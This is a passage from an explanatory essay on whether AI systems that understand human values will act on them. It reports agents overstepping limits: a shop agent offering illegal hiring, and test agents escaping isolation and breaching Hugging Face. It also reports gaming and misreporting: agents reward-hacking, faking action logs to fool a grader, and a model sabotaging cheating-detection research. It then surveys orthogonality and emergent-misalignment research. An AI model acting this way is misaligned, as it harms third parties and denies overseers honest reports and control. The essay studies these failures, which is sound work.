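The onion contract is harder to classify. An engineer asked to fix a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Cash proposed a contract for 400 pounds, which the engineer would buy directly. If the market price in January was above the agreed price, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts for onions, and Cash cancelled the plan. The models may never have learned about this law, or they may have failed to connect it with the request. Anthropic does not report asking them about the law separately, so either explanation is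 possible. Many human shopkeepers wouldn't know the law either, though some might have asked a lawyer before agreeing to what was effectively a bet on onion prices.

Claudius's attempt to hire a guard is a clearer case of an AI not using what it knew. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Nobody had pressed it to hire anyone. After a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ people, Claudius replied, "This would need CEO approval anyway". It evidently knew the rule but had not applied it when it made the offer.

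Claudius also misunderstood a vote. Staff were choosing a name for the chief executive, and one of them claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The same person then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague called Mihir. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. Pressure may explain why Claudius accepted the votes, but not why it thought they appointed someone. In Searle's terms, the vote counted as choosing a name, not as appointing anyone. Claudius had some concept of an election, but it treated this one as having a power that nobody had given it.

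One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. This suggests that it had often failed to use what it knew or could easily have found out, though the tools had improved at the same time. The evidence also consists of striking episodes that a company selected about its own product, and it does not show how often Claudius recognised and refused illegal or unauthorised requests.

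### The breach of Hugging Face

The shop's mistakes mostly led to lost revenue and a few cancelled plans. In July 2026, AI agents committed a more serious violation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that, during internal tests of hacking ability, its models got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

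The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members at METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. The instructions were clear that the agent should use only that flaw and would fail the task if it used another approach. But the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw.

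OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flags without completing the tasks. They thought the flags alone would not be enough, because they had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that a grader would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check.

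The agents then looked for ways to deceive the grader they imagined. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked, and gained access to private databases and code. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

The agents' chains of thought, the reasoning they wrote out before acting, are the evidence that they knew this was wrong. METR concluded that the agents "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical", but joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and were inclined to help their peers. One agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. These judgements are stronger evidence than the answers in *PrivacyLens* because the agents made them while deciding what to do, without being asked. Ignorance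 of the rule is therefore a poor explanation for most of what happened.

### What the concealment shows

At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked entries, though all the fakes METR found were small tests. When a person hides something, that usually suggests they know it isn't allowed. But the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated grader, and METR found none that spoke of fooling people.

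The concealment shows that the agents understood what they thought the grader would penalise, since an agent with no idea of the rule would have had no reason to disguise breaking it. They treated the rule about using only the specified flaw as an obstacle to plan around, much as the delivery robot might treat the risk of complaints. But an agent could disguise a breach without recognising any reason to follow the rule apart from the score.

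Some deception had targets other than the grader. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocuous description. When METR had an AI system review the episode, the system suggested that the behaviour might be less concerning because other agents on the message board had approved it. But approval counts as permission only if it comes from someone entitled to give it, and the other agents had no authority over Hugging Face's property.

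The agents could handle ideas such as permission, ownership and commitment. On the message board, they marked who owned a piece of work, asked others to hold off, and gave one another a chance to veto plans. Some apologised for false alarms. After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. Another agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its chance of passing. It hesitated, then wrote that fairness required it to go ahead.

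The agents didn't follow these conventions reliably. One agent invited objections to a plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to raise any. The sacrifices are weaker evidence of principle than they look, because agents often volunteered when they thought they had little chance of passing anyway. Even so, the agents' conduct shows that they could use norms to coordinate. They gave far more weight to one another's claims than to Hugging Face's.

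### Other explanations for the breach

OpenAI's training may have made the agents more inclined to seek a passing score than to stay within their instructions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists reward hacking among its lessons for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The report also says that persistence is valuable but can make misalignment worse. This combination is especially dangerous when a task is impossible, because an agent that never gives up has only forbidden methods left to try.

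The tasks' focus on hacking probably contributed too. An agent told to break into one program might easily go on to break into another, and the test deliberately ran without some of the usual safeguards against hacking. But Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) notes that other OpenAI agents cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, which a hacking setting cannot explain.

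Once agents reached the message board, they received requests and assignments from other agents, and METR thinks some may have taken these as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent that read the messages this way would have faced a conflict between its original instructions and what looked like a new assignment. This could explain why so many joined the attack, but not why the first agents began to look for ways to cheat.

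Weak enforcement may also have played a part. CyberScoop reported that the behaviour behind the breach had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. If training never penalised the models for using unauthorised message boards, and sometimes rewarded the results, they could have learned that the ban on communicating didn't matter. This is conjecture, because METR's investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

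Even if these explanations are correct, the agents could have known that the attack was wrong. The explanations address why that knowledge had so little effect, which also depends on whether understanding a value gives a system any reason to act on it. They also suggest different remedies. METR thinks the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. That would have protected Hugging Face without making the agents respect anyone's property.

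METR's conclusions about what the agents knew are less certain than its account of what they did. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the internal research model that made up about 95% of the agents, and had far too many transcripts to read. They left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing. It might have played down their deceptions, or credited them with scruples they barely expressed. A chain of thought can also mention ethics without the remark influencing what follows.

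The breach does not seem to stem from a quirk of one company's models. METR mentions that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and refers to a UK AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests. These cases do not show how often agents cross such lines in ordinary work, because all of these agents were being tested on their ability to hack, and OpenAI selected the transcripts it gave METR by searching for signs of the intrusion or use of the message board.

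### What people expect of an AI delegate

Even an agent that treated people's norms as limits on its own actions would have to know which norms applied to it. It could copy what a decent person would do in its place, but people may expect something different from a machine acting for someone else.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this with 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. In the first experiment, 1,153 British participants read about a game in which one player divides £10 and the other has to accept the result. They rated how appropriate each of 11 possible divisions was, on a scale from −1 to 1. Some participants rated divisions made by the first player, while others rated divisions made by a language model to which that player had left the decision.

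Participants earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen division matched the most common rating. This gave them a reason to report the standard they thought others shared. It also avoided the main problem with the American survey of everyday norms, in which people may have been stating their own preferences.

Participants rated an equal split the most appropriate choice in both versions. But they rated eight of the 11 divisions, all those that gave the other player £7 or less, as less appropriate when a language model made them. The largest difference, about 0.21 points, was for giving the other player £4. Even an equal split scored about 0.20 points lower, which suggests that some people disapproved of delegating the decision at all. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the difference shrank as the other player's share rose above £4 and was not statistically significant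 at £8 or more.

The second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, used a game in which one player offers to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Participants thought it no more appropriate to reject a stingy offer from a language model than the same offer from a person. They did think it more appropriate to reject a generous offer when it came from a model, by 0.12 to 0.17 points for offers of more than half the money. They had no significant objection to a model rejecting offers on somebody's behalf.

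Niszczota and Antoniou infer that people expect a model acting for someone to avoid being stingy when the other side has no say, and also to avoid giving away too much of that person's money. Seymour Cash's refunds would fail the second requirement. Cash was giving away somebody else's revenue, whereas a shopkeeper who gives refunds out of her own pocket bears the cost herself. An agent that had learned generosity from people spending their own money could easily make this mistake.

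The differences in these ratings are small, and both samples come from rich Western countries. The ratings also measure what people call appropriate, which can differ from what they do. In an earlier experiment that Niszczota and Antoniou discuss, Borthakur and colleagues found that people were less likely to reject generous offers from an AI system than from a person. If both findings hold, people are more likely to accept an over-generous offer from an AI than from a person, even though they think it more appropriate to reject the AI's offer. An agent that learned only from which offers people accepted could therefore learn to give away its user's money.

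## Would a system that understood human values act on them?

Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face recognised that the attack was wrong and joined it anyway. Many people find it hard to believe that a far more capable machine could fail in this way. They argue that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would surely understand what people wanted from it. The usual reply is that it would understand this but might not act on it.

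### A brilliant machine that makes foolish mistakes

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a well-known version of the objection in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018). He lists scenarios that people worried about AI had used as warnings, such as a machine that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, or one that puts everyone on a dopamine drip because it was told to maximise happiness. Pinker thinks these stories refute themselves, because they require a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but unable to understand a simple request. In his view, working out what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence.

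He was right about requests like that one, which today's language models rarely take literally. But earlier in the same article, Pinker argues that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", so a superhuman machine need not want to dominate anybody. By the same reasoning, it need not want what its makers intended. A machine whose only goal was the water level could understand its instructions perfectly, foresee that opening the gates would drown the town, and open them anyway.

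Some critics make a more careful version of the objection: a machine that ignored everybody shouting at it to stop would have to be badly confused, and would also bungle its attempts to keep people from switching it off. This is a good argument about a machine that fails to notice the shouting, but it doesn't apply to one that predicts the shouting accurately and gives it no weight.

In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell questions whether intelligence and goals can be separated. She disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Mitchell says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which someone could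 insert goals. Human intelligence is bound up with people's values, sense of self and culture, and she thinks a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop its goals through its own upbringing.

Her evidence comes mainly from humans, so it can't rule out other designs. Upbringing also guarantees little about its results, since people raised in the same town can turn out honest or dishonest. But she may well be right that nobody can directly write a goal into a capable system. Developers of language models shape behaviour with examples and rewards, and have no reliable way to check what goals a model has acquired, which makes it harder to be confident that a system shares its makers' values.

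### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI as a threat to humanity's survival contains a logical flaw. They set out the case as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

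Müller and Cannon think both premises can be true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human mental abilities. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Would it escape human control? | Could it go with any goal? |
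|---|---|---|
| Skill at reaching a given goal | Doubtful | Yes |
| The full range of human abilities | Yes | Doubtful |

Müller and Cannon illustrate the first doubt with game-playing programs. A Go program can play better than any person without being a danger, because it never considers anything beyond the board. It would become dangerous if it noticed that it couldn't win while switched off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. To have those thoughts, it would need to consider what affected its chances outside the game. They see no principled reason why a system that could do this would never ask whether winning at Go mattered. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

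The other doubt comes from how people behave. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to think it was a waste of a life. A machine that surpassed people in every mental ability should be able to do the same.

### Reflecting on a goal without changing it

Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that skill at reaching goals is enough for the argument. A machine with enough of this skill would consider anything that affected its goal, including bank robbery and its own off switch. It could also consider moral claims, such as that killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal.

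The machine's conclusion would depend on what "bad" meant. If it meant "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim would be false, because "other things being equal" already holds the number of wins fixed, and a more intelligent machine would be less likely to believe it. If "bad" meant "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the machine could agree that the claim was true and still carry on with its plan, because it cared only about Go.

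Häggström also explains why a machine might keep its goal after thinking about it. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Preserving ecosystems would produce fewer, so it keeps its goal.

There are exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it could find unless the machine adopted ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine complied, the AI would maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The machine would agree because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

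This is a good answer to the charge that the argument depends on two meanings of "intelligence". But it assumes that the machine has one settled final goal and checks it before making any change. Häggström admits some circularity here, because the possibility of such stable goals is part of what he is defending. He suggests that people change their aims partly because they are confused about what they ultimately want. A language model trained on human writing might have similarly unsettled aims, so reflection could change them. However, Müller and Cannon give little reason to expect those aims to move towards ours.

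### Whether moral judgements motivate

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral knowledge alone can move anyone to act. David Hume thought that beliefs could not motivate without desires. On his view, a man who believes it is unfair to push into a queue will stay in his place only if he also cares about fairness, or wants something he might lose by pushing in. Immanuel Kant thought that reason could motivate by itself, so a man who understood why pushing in was wrong would have a motive not to do it. On Kant's view, a better reasoner would see more clearly what was right and be readier to do it.

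Häggström lists three conditions for a superintelligence to become moral simply by being intelligent. Objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. In its strong form, internalism says that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something necessarily has a reason or motive to do it. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely to reject internalism, so the actual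 share is probably lower.

Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. Strong internalists usually accept that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics and give sound moral advice, yet feel no motivation to follow any of it. They deny only that she is making sincere moral judgements when she uses the word "ought". They could say the same of a machine that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone, so their view does not rule out such a machine.

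A Kantian could object that this treats the dispute too much as one about words. If morality follows from rationality itself, the professor is making a mistake in her reasoning, and a superintelligence should make fewer mistakes. But to show this, the Kantian would have to find the error in the reasoning of a machine that wanted only paperclips and pursued them consistently. Kant's own arguments are about agents who choose their aims for reasons, and it is unclear whether a paperclip maximiser would be such an agent.

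The philosopher Peter Railton offers a more empirical reason for hope. He draws on evidence about psychopaths, among other things, to suggest that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may be connected with learning to respond to its other features. A system with high general intelligence might then develop both abilities by default. Dung replies that Railton's argument concerns the ability to reason about morality, while the orthogonality thesis concerns a system's goals.

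Dung also points to current practice in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much reward as it can. Developers can choose almost any reward and train a system to pursue it well. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended. But Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system for a wide range of complex real-world tasks. For example, if running a business well required keeping promises, training a system to do it might limit which goals the system could develop.

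Even a superintelligence that acted on moral truth might not respect people. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of a case in which maximising pleasure is the right thing to do. A machine compelled to do this would turn as much matter as it could into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. It would convert human brains too, because they are far from the best arrangement. Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way for people as a compromise.

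### Knowing without caring

In 2013, the AI safety writer Rob Bensinger replied to the incoherence objection that the genie knows but doesn't care, and many researchers still use this reply. In his example, a man asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and gets a disaster. He considers whether the machine was too stupid to understand him, too weak to help or created to hate him, and rejects all three explanations. He overlooks the possibility that it understood him perfectly but had a different goal.

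*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a story to show how a goal can differ from what its author meant. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have a device, the Outcome Pump, that makes a chosen outcome happen by any physically possible route. The pump doesn't understand English, so you select your mother's image in its scanner and set it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

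You could rule out explosions, but then your mother might fall from a window and break her neck. Each correction excludes one disaster and leaves others that you haven't thought of. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes all the values by which you would judge the result. For example, you want your mother to be alive, unhurt and not terrified. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would prefer the dog to survive.

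The pump does not understand what you meant, so the story shows only how hard it is to specify a goal. Bensinger argues that understanding would not help if the goal stayed the same. Suppose the explosion would carry your mother 150 metres and a firefighter would carry her 40. A pump that could predict your grief in detail would still choose the explosion, because your grief doesn't affect the distance.

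The pump also has a regret button, and it gives a very low value to any future in which you press it. In the story, a burning beam kills you before you can reach the button. A more intelligent system could likewise treat a developer's disapproval as something to prevent by whatever means worked.

The obvious remedy is to make "do what we mean" the system's goal. Bensinger did not rule this out, but argued that programmers would have to build in the goal before the system became dangerous, using their own limited understanding of values. They could not ask the finished superintelligence how to build the goal, and by the time the system understood their mistake, it might have no reason to correct it.

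Researchers often use contraception to illustrate how a system could understand human values without acting on them. Natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children. People have understood this since Darwin, but few have concluded that they should stop using contraception. Learning what produced a desire doesn't make people adopt the purpose behind it. The comparison is imperfect because developers, unlike natural selection, can explain what they are aiming for, test a system and retrain it when it goes wrong.

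Language models have also changed the order Bensinger expected, in which programmers would have to specify a goal before their system could understand what they meant. A language model first learns a great deal about human concepts, and developers then use that knowledge to train its conduct. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, for example, a model criticises and compares answers using written principles, and its judgements become training data. Developers no longer have to translate every value into code. But this training rewards answers that the judging model approves of, so it could teach a system to satisfy the judge without caring about the principles.

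### What GPT-4 changed

Soon after GPT-4 appeared, researchers began to argue about whether it had made alignment easier. Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) accepts that MIRI researchers always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But he argues that they underestimated how soon developers would make progress on value identification, which means obtaining a usable function that rates how good an outcome is by human standards.

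GPT-4 usually gives a sensible answer when asked whether an outcome is good or bad. Barnett distinguishes this from merely understanding human values, because a system that understood them might lie about them or say nothing. He thought GPT-4 was close to an average person at judging outcomes, and that developers could soon use such answers to assess what another system planned to do. He claims that MIRI researchers had described two difficult problems, specifying human values and getting an AI to pursue them, and that the first had turned out easier than they suggested. He does not claim that progress on the first would make an AI care about good outcomes.

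Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He had stressed the complexity of values because developers would have to get that complexity into a system's goals, using methods he considered unreliable. In May 2024, he made a similar point in a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. One reviewer of Barnett's post found the note implausible and thought people had changed their minds without noticing. Whoever is right about the history, a usable source of human judgements only partly solves the problem if the system being judged has other aims.

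One participant compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answered what was good. Such a call also provides a convenient human judgement, but nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others objected that a stranger would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model could check each step of a plan as another system produced it. This seems a real advantage for a safety check like Worden's, provided that the planning system could not mislead the model or ignore its output.

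Soares thought that questions with familiar answers did not test the hardest part. GPT-4 could say what to do if Alice was in labour and your car had a flat tyre. He thought it was much harder to identify a goal that would still be good if a powerful system pursued it as far as possible. He doubted that people could do this directly either, but thought sufficiently careful people might do it indirectly.

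Optimisation makes the judge's errors more serious. Suppose a judge scores plans from 0 to 10. It is nearly always right, but it gives a 10 to one disastrous plan in every 10,000, and it never gives a sound plan more than 9. Another system generates plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score.

| Plans considered | Chance of carrying out a disastrous plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
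| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but a wider search makes the system more likely to find one of the judge's rare mistakes. A system that learned which kinds of plan the judge gets wrong would find one even sooner.

Developers could instead have an AI propose the kinds of plan that decent people make, and use the judge only to reject bad ones. Modern image generators similarly produce convincing faces because they learn what faces typically look like, whereas a program that keeps changing a picture to raise a face detector's score may end up with something grotesque. This approach to planning would be safer, but it would miss some unusual plans that were better than anything people would think of. Competing companies might be unwilling to accept that.

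A year later, Barnett said he had been careless with his wording and restated one of his main points. His point was that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, unlike the machines in earlier thought experiments, which followed instructions literally. This is true of most everyday requests and supports his argument, but it is weaker evidence about situations where doing what the user meant would prevent a system from getting a high score, as the Hugging Face attack illustrates.

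### Strange motives and safe behaviour

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect a superintelligence to understand people very well. They worry about its motives, because developers do not design these directly but adjust an AI's network until it behaves as they want. Many different motives could produce the same good behaviour in training. Our ancestors' liking for sweet food helped them find energy, but it now leads people to buy sweeteners with almost no calories. An AI might similarly come to want things only loosely connected to what its developers had rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a powerful enough AI would use the world's resources to get those things, and that people would die as a result, even though the AI had nothing against them.

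The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied later that year in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He accepts that an AI's motives may be strange, but argues that it could still be safe if it follows instructions and refuses to seize power in the situations it actually faces. Similarly, an image classifier may rely on features that no person would use, and a specially made picture may fool it, but it can still recognise cats in ordinary photographs. Carlsmith thinks an AI would need almost perfect values only if people let it reshape the world without supervision.

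This seems right, since people rely on colleagues whose deepest values they don't share. But a real opportunity to seize power may differ from every test that developers can safely run, so good behaviour in those tests is limited evidence of how a system would act if it had one. Carlsmith also treats this as a central problem, but is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares about solving it.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

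Experiments have shown that training can quickly change how a language model uses what it knows. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which users asked for coding help and received code with undisclosed security flaws. The examples did not discuss ethics. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

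In a comparison, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the users asked for it to teach a class on computer security, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. As with the twitch and the wink, the same act had different meanings, since providing the code counted as deception in the first case and as help in the second. The difference in results suggests that the training affected something related to that distinction, as well as the model's programming habits.

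OpenAI researchers later looked at what had changed inside models that became misaligned, and found a pattern of activity associated with morally questionable characters. Adjusting this pattern could make the misbehaviour stronger or weaker. Training on a few hundred good examples could largely restore the model's earlier conduct.

Anthropic reported a more realistic case in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in environments taken from the company's own work. The model learned to cheat, and other misconduct appeared at about the same time. When asked to work on code for research into detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the other misconduct mostly disappeared.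 Here too, the effect of cheating on the model's other behavior depended partly on whether the cheating counted as breaking a rule.

None of these experiments directly tested whether the models' knowledge of norms survived training, for example by giving them the survey about buses and churches before and after. But there is good indirect evidence that it did. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular phrase. The model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present but mostly behaved normally without it, so the training had not erased what it needed to behave well. A few hundred examples would also probably be too few to teach a model human norms from scratch. In related work, models trained to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure, although nobody had trained them to describe it.

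A survey would be hard to interpret. Betley's model also gave more false answers to factual questions, so a low score on a test of norms might reflect dishonesty rather than ignorance. Researchers could instead use probes to look for knowledge of the norms in the model's internal activity.

These results are evidence that changing one of a model's habits can also change other parts of its conduct. This could be dangerous, since a small fault in training might spread. But Yudkowsky thought that Betley's finding might be good news, because it suggested that various kinds of good behaviour had become linked inside the model. If so, training a model to be honest in one area might make it more trustworthy in others. The evidence for a lasting change of motives is limited, because many of the misaligned answers were only remarks in a conversation, which a model might produce while playing a villain.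 The sabotage is stronger evidence, but it also took place in a test.

### How much understanding respect requires

An AI could respect some things without understanding them well. A visitor who sees a row of shoes outside a mosque can take off her own without knowing the reason for the custom. A guest who hears that nobody sits in the late grandfather's chair can choose another one, even if he thinks the custom is superstitious. They don't need a complete account of human values, but they do need to recognise that something may matter to somebody and let that stop them, even when it is inconvenient.

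If this is enough in many cases, an AI could respect people's customs without sharing their reasons for them. It could leave the chair empty, or ask the family before moving it. This restraint also seems less vulnerable to small errors than trying to work out what is best for the family and bring it about. An AI that wrongly thought the chair mattered would lose very little by leaving it where it was.

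Some understanding is still necessary. A robot can't make an exception for the chair if its world model contains only obstacles, and it has to know whose permission to ask for.

Sometimes leaving things alone is not enough, as when a lorry is about to crush the bicycle. If the family's house is on fire and the robot can save either the chair or a new television, but not both, a robot that understood what the chair meant to the family would probably save the chair, even though the television may cost a hundred times as much.

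The more power a system has, the more it would need to understand about people to act on their values. A town might ask an AI to redesign its bus routes so that night-shift workers could get to the hospital. The cheapest plan might cancel a Sunday bus that six elderly people take to chapel. If the AI asked them about it, they might say they didn't want to be any trouble. To judge how much weight to give that answer, it would need to know something about politeness and about what the chapel meant to people who might see nobody else all week.
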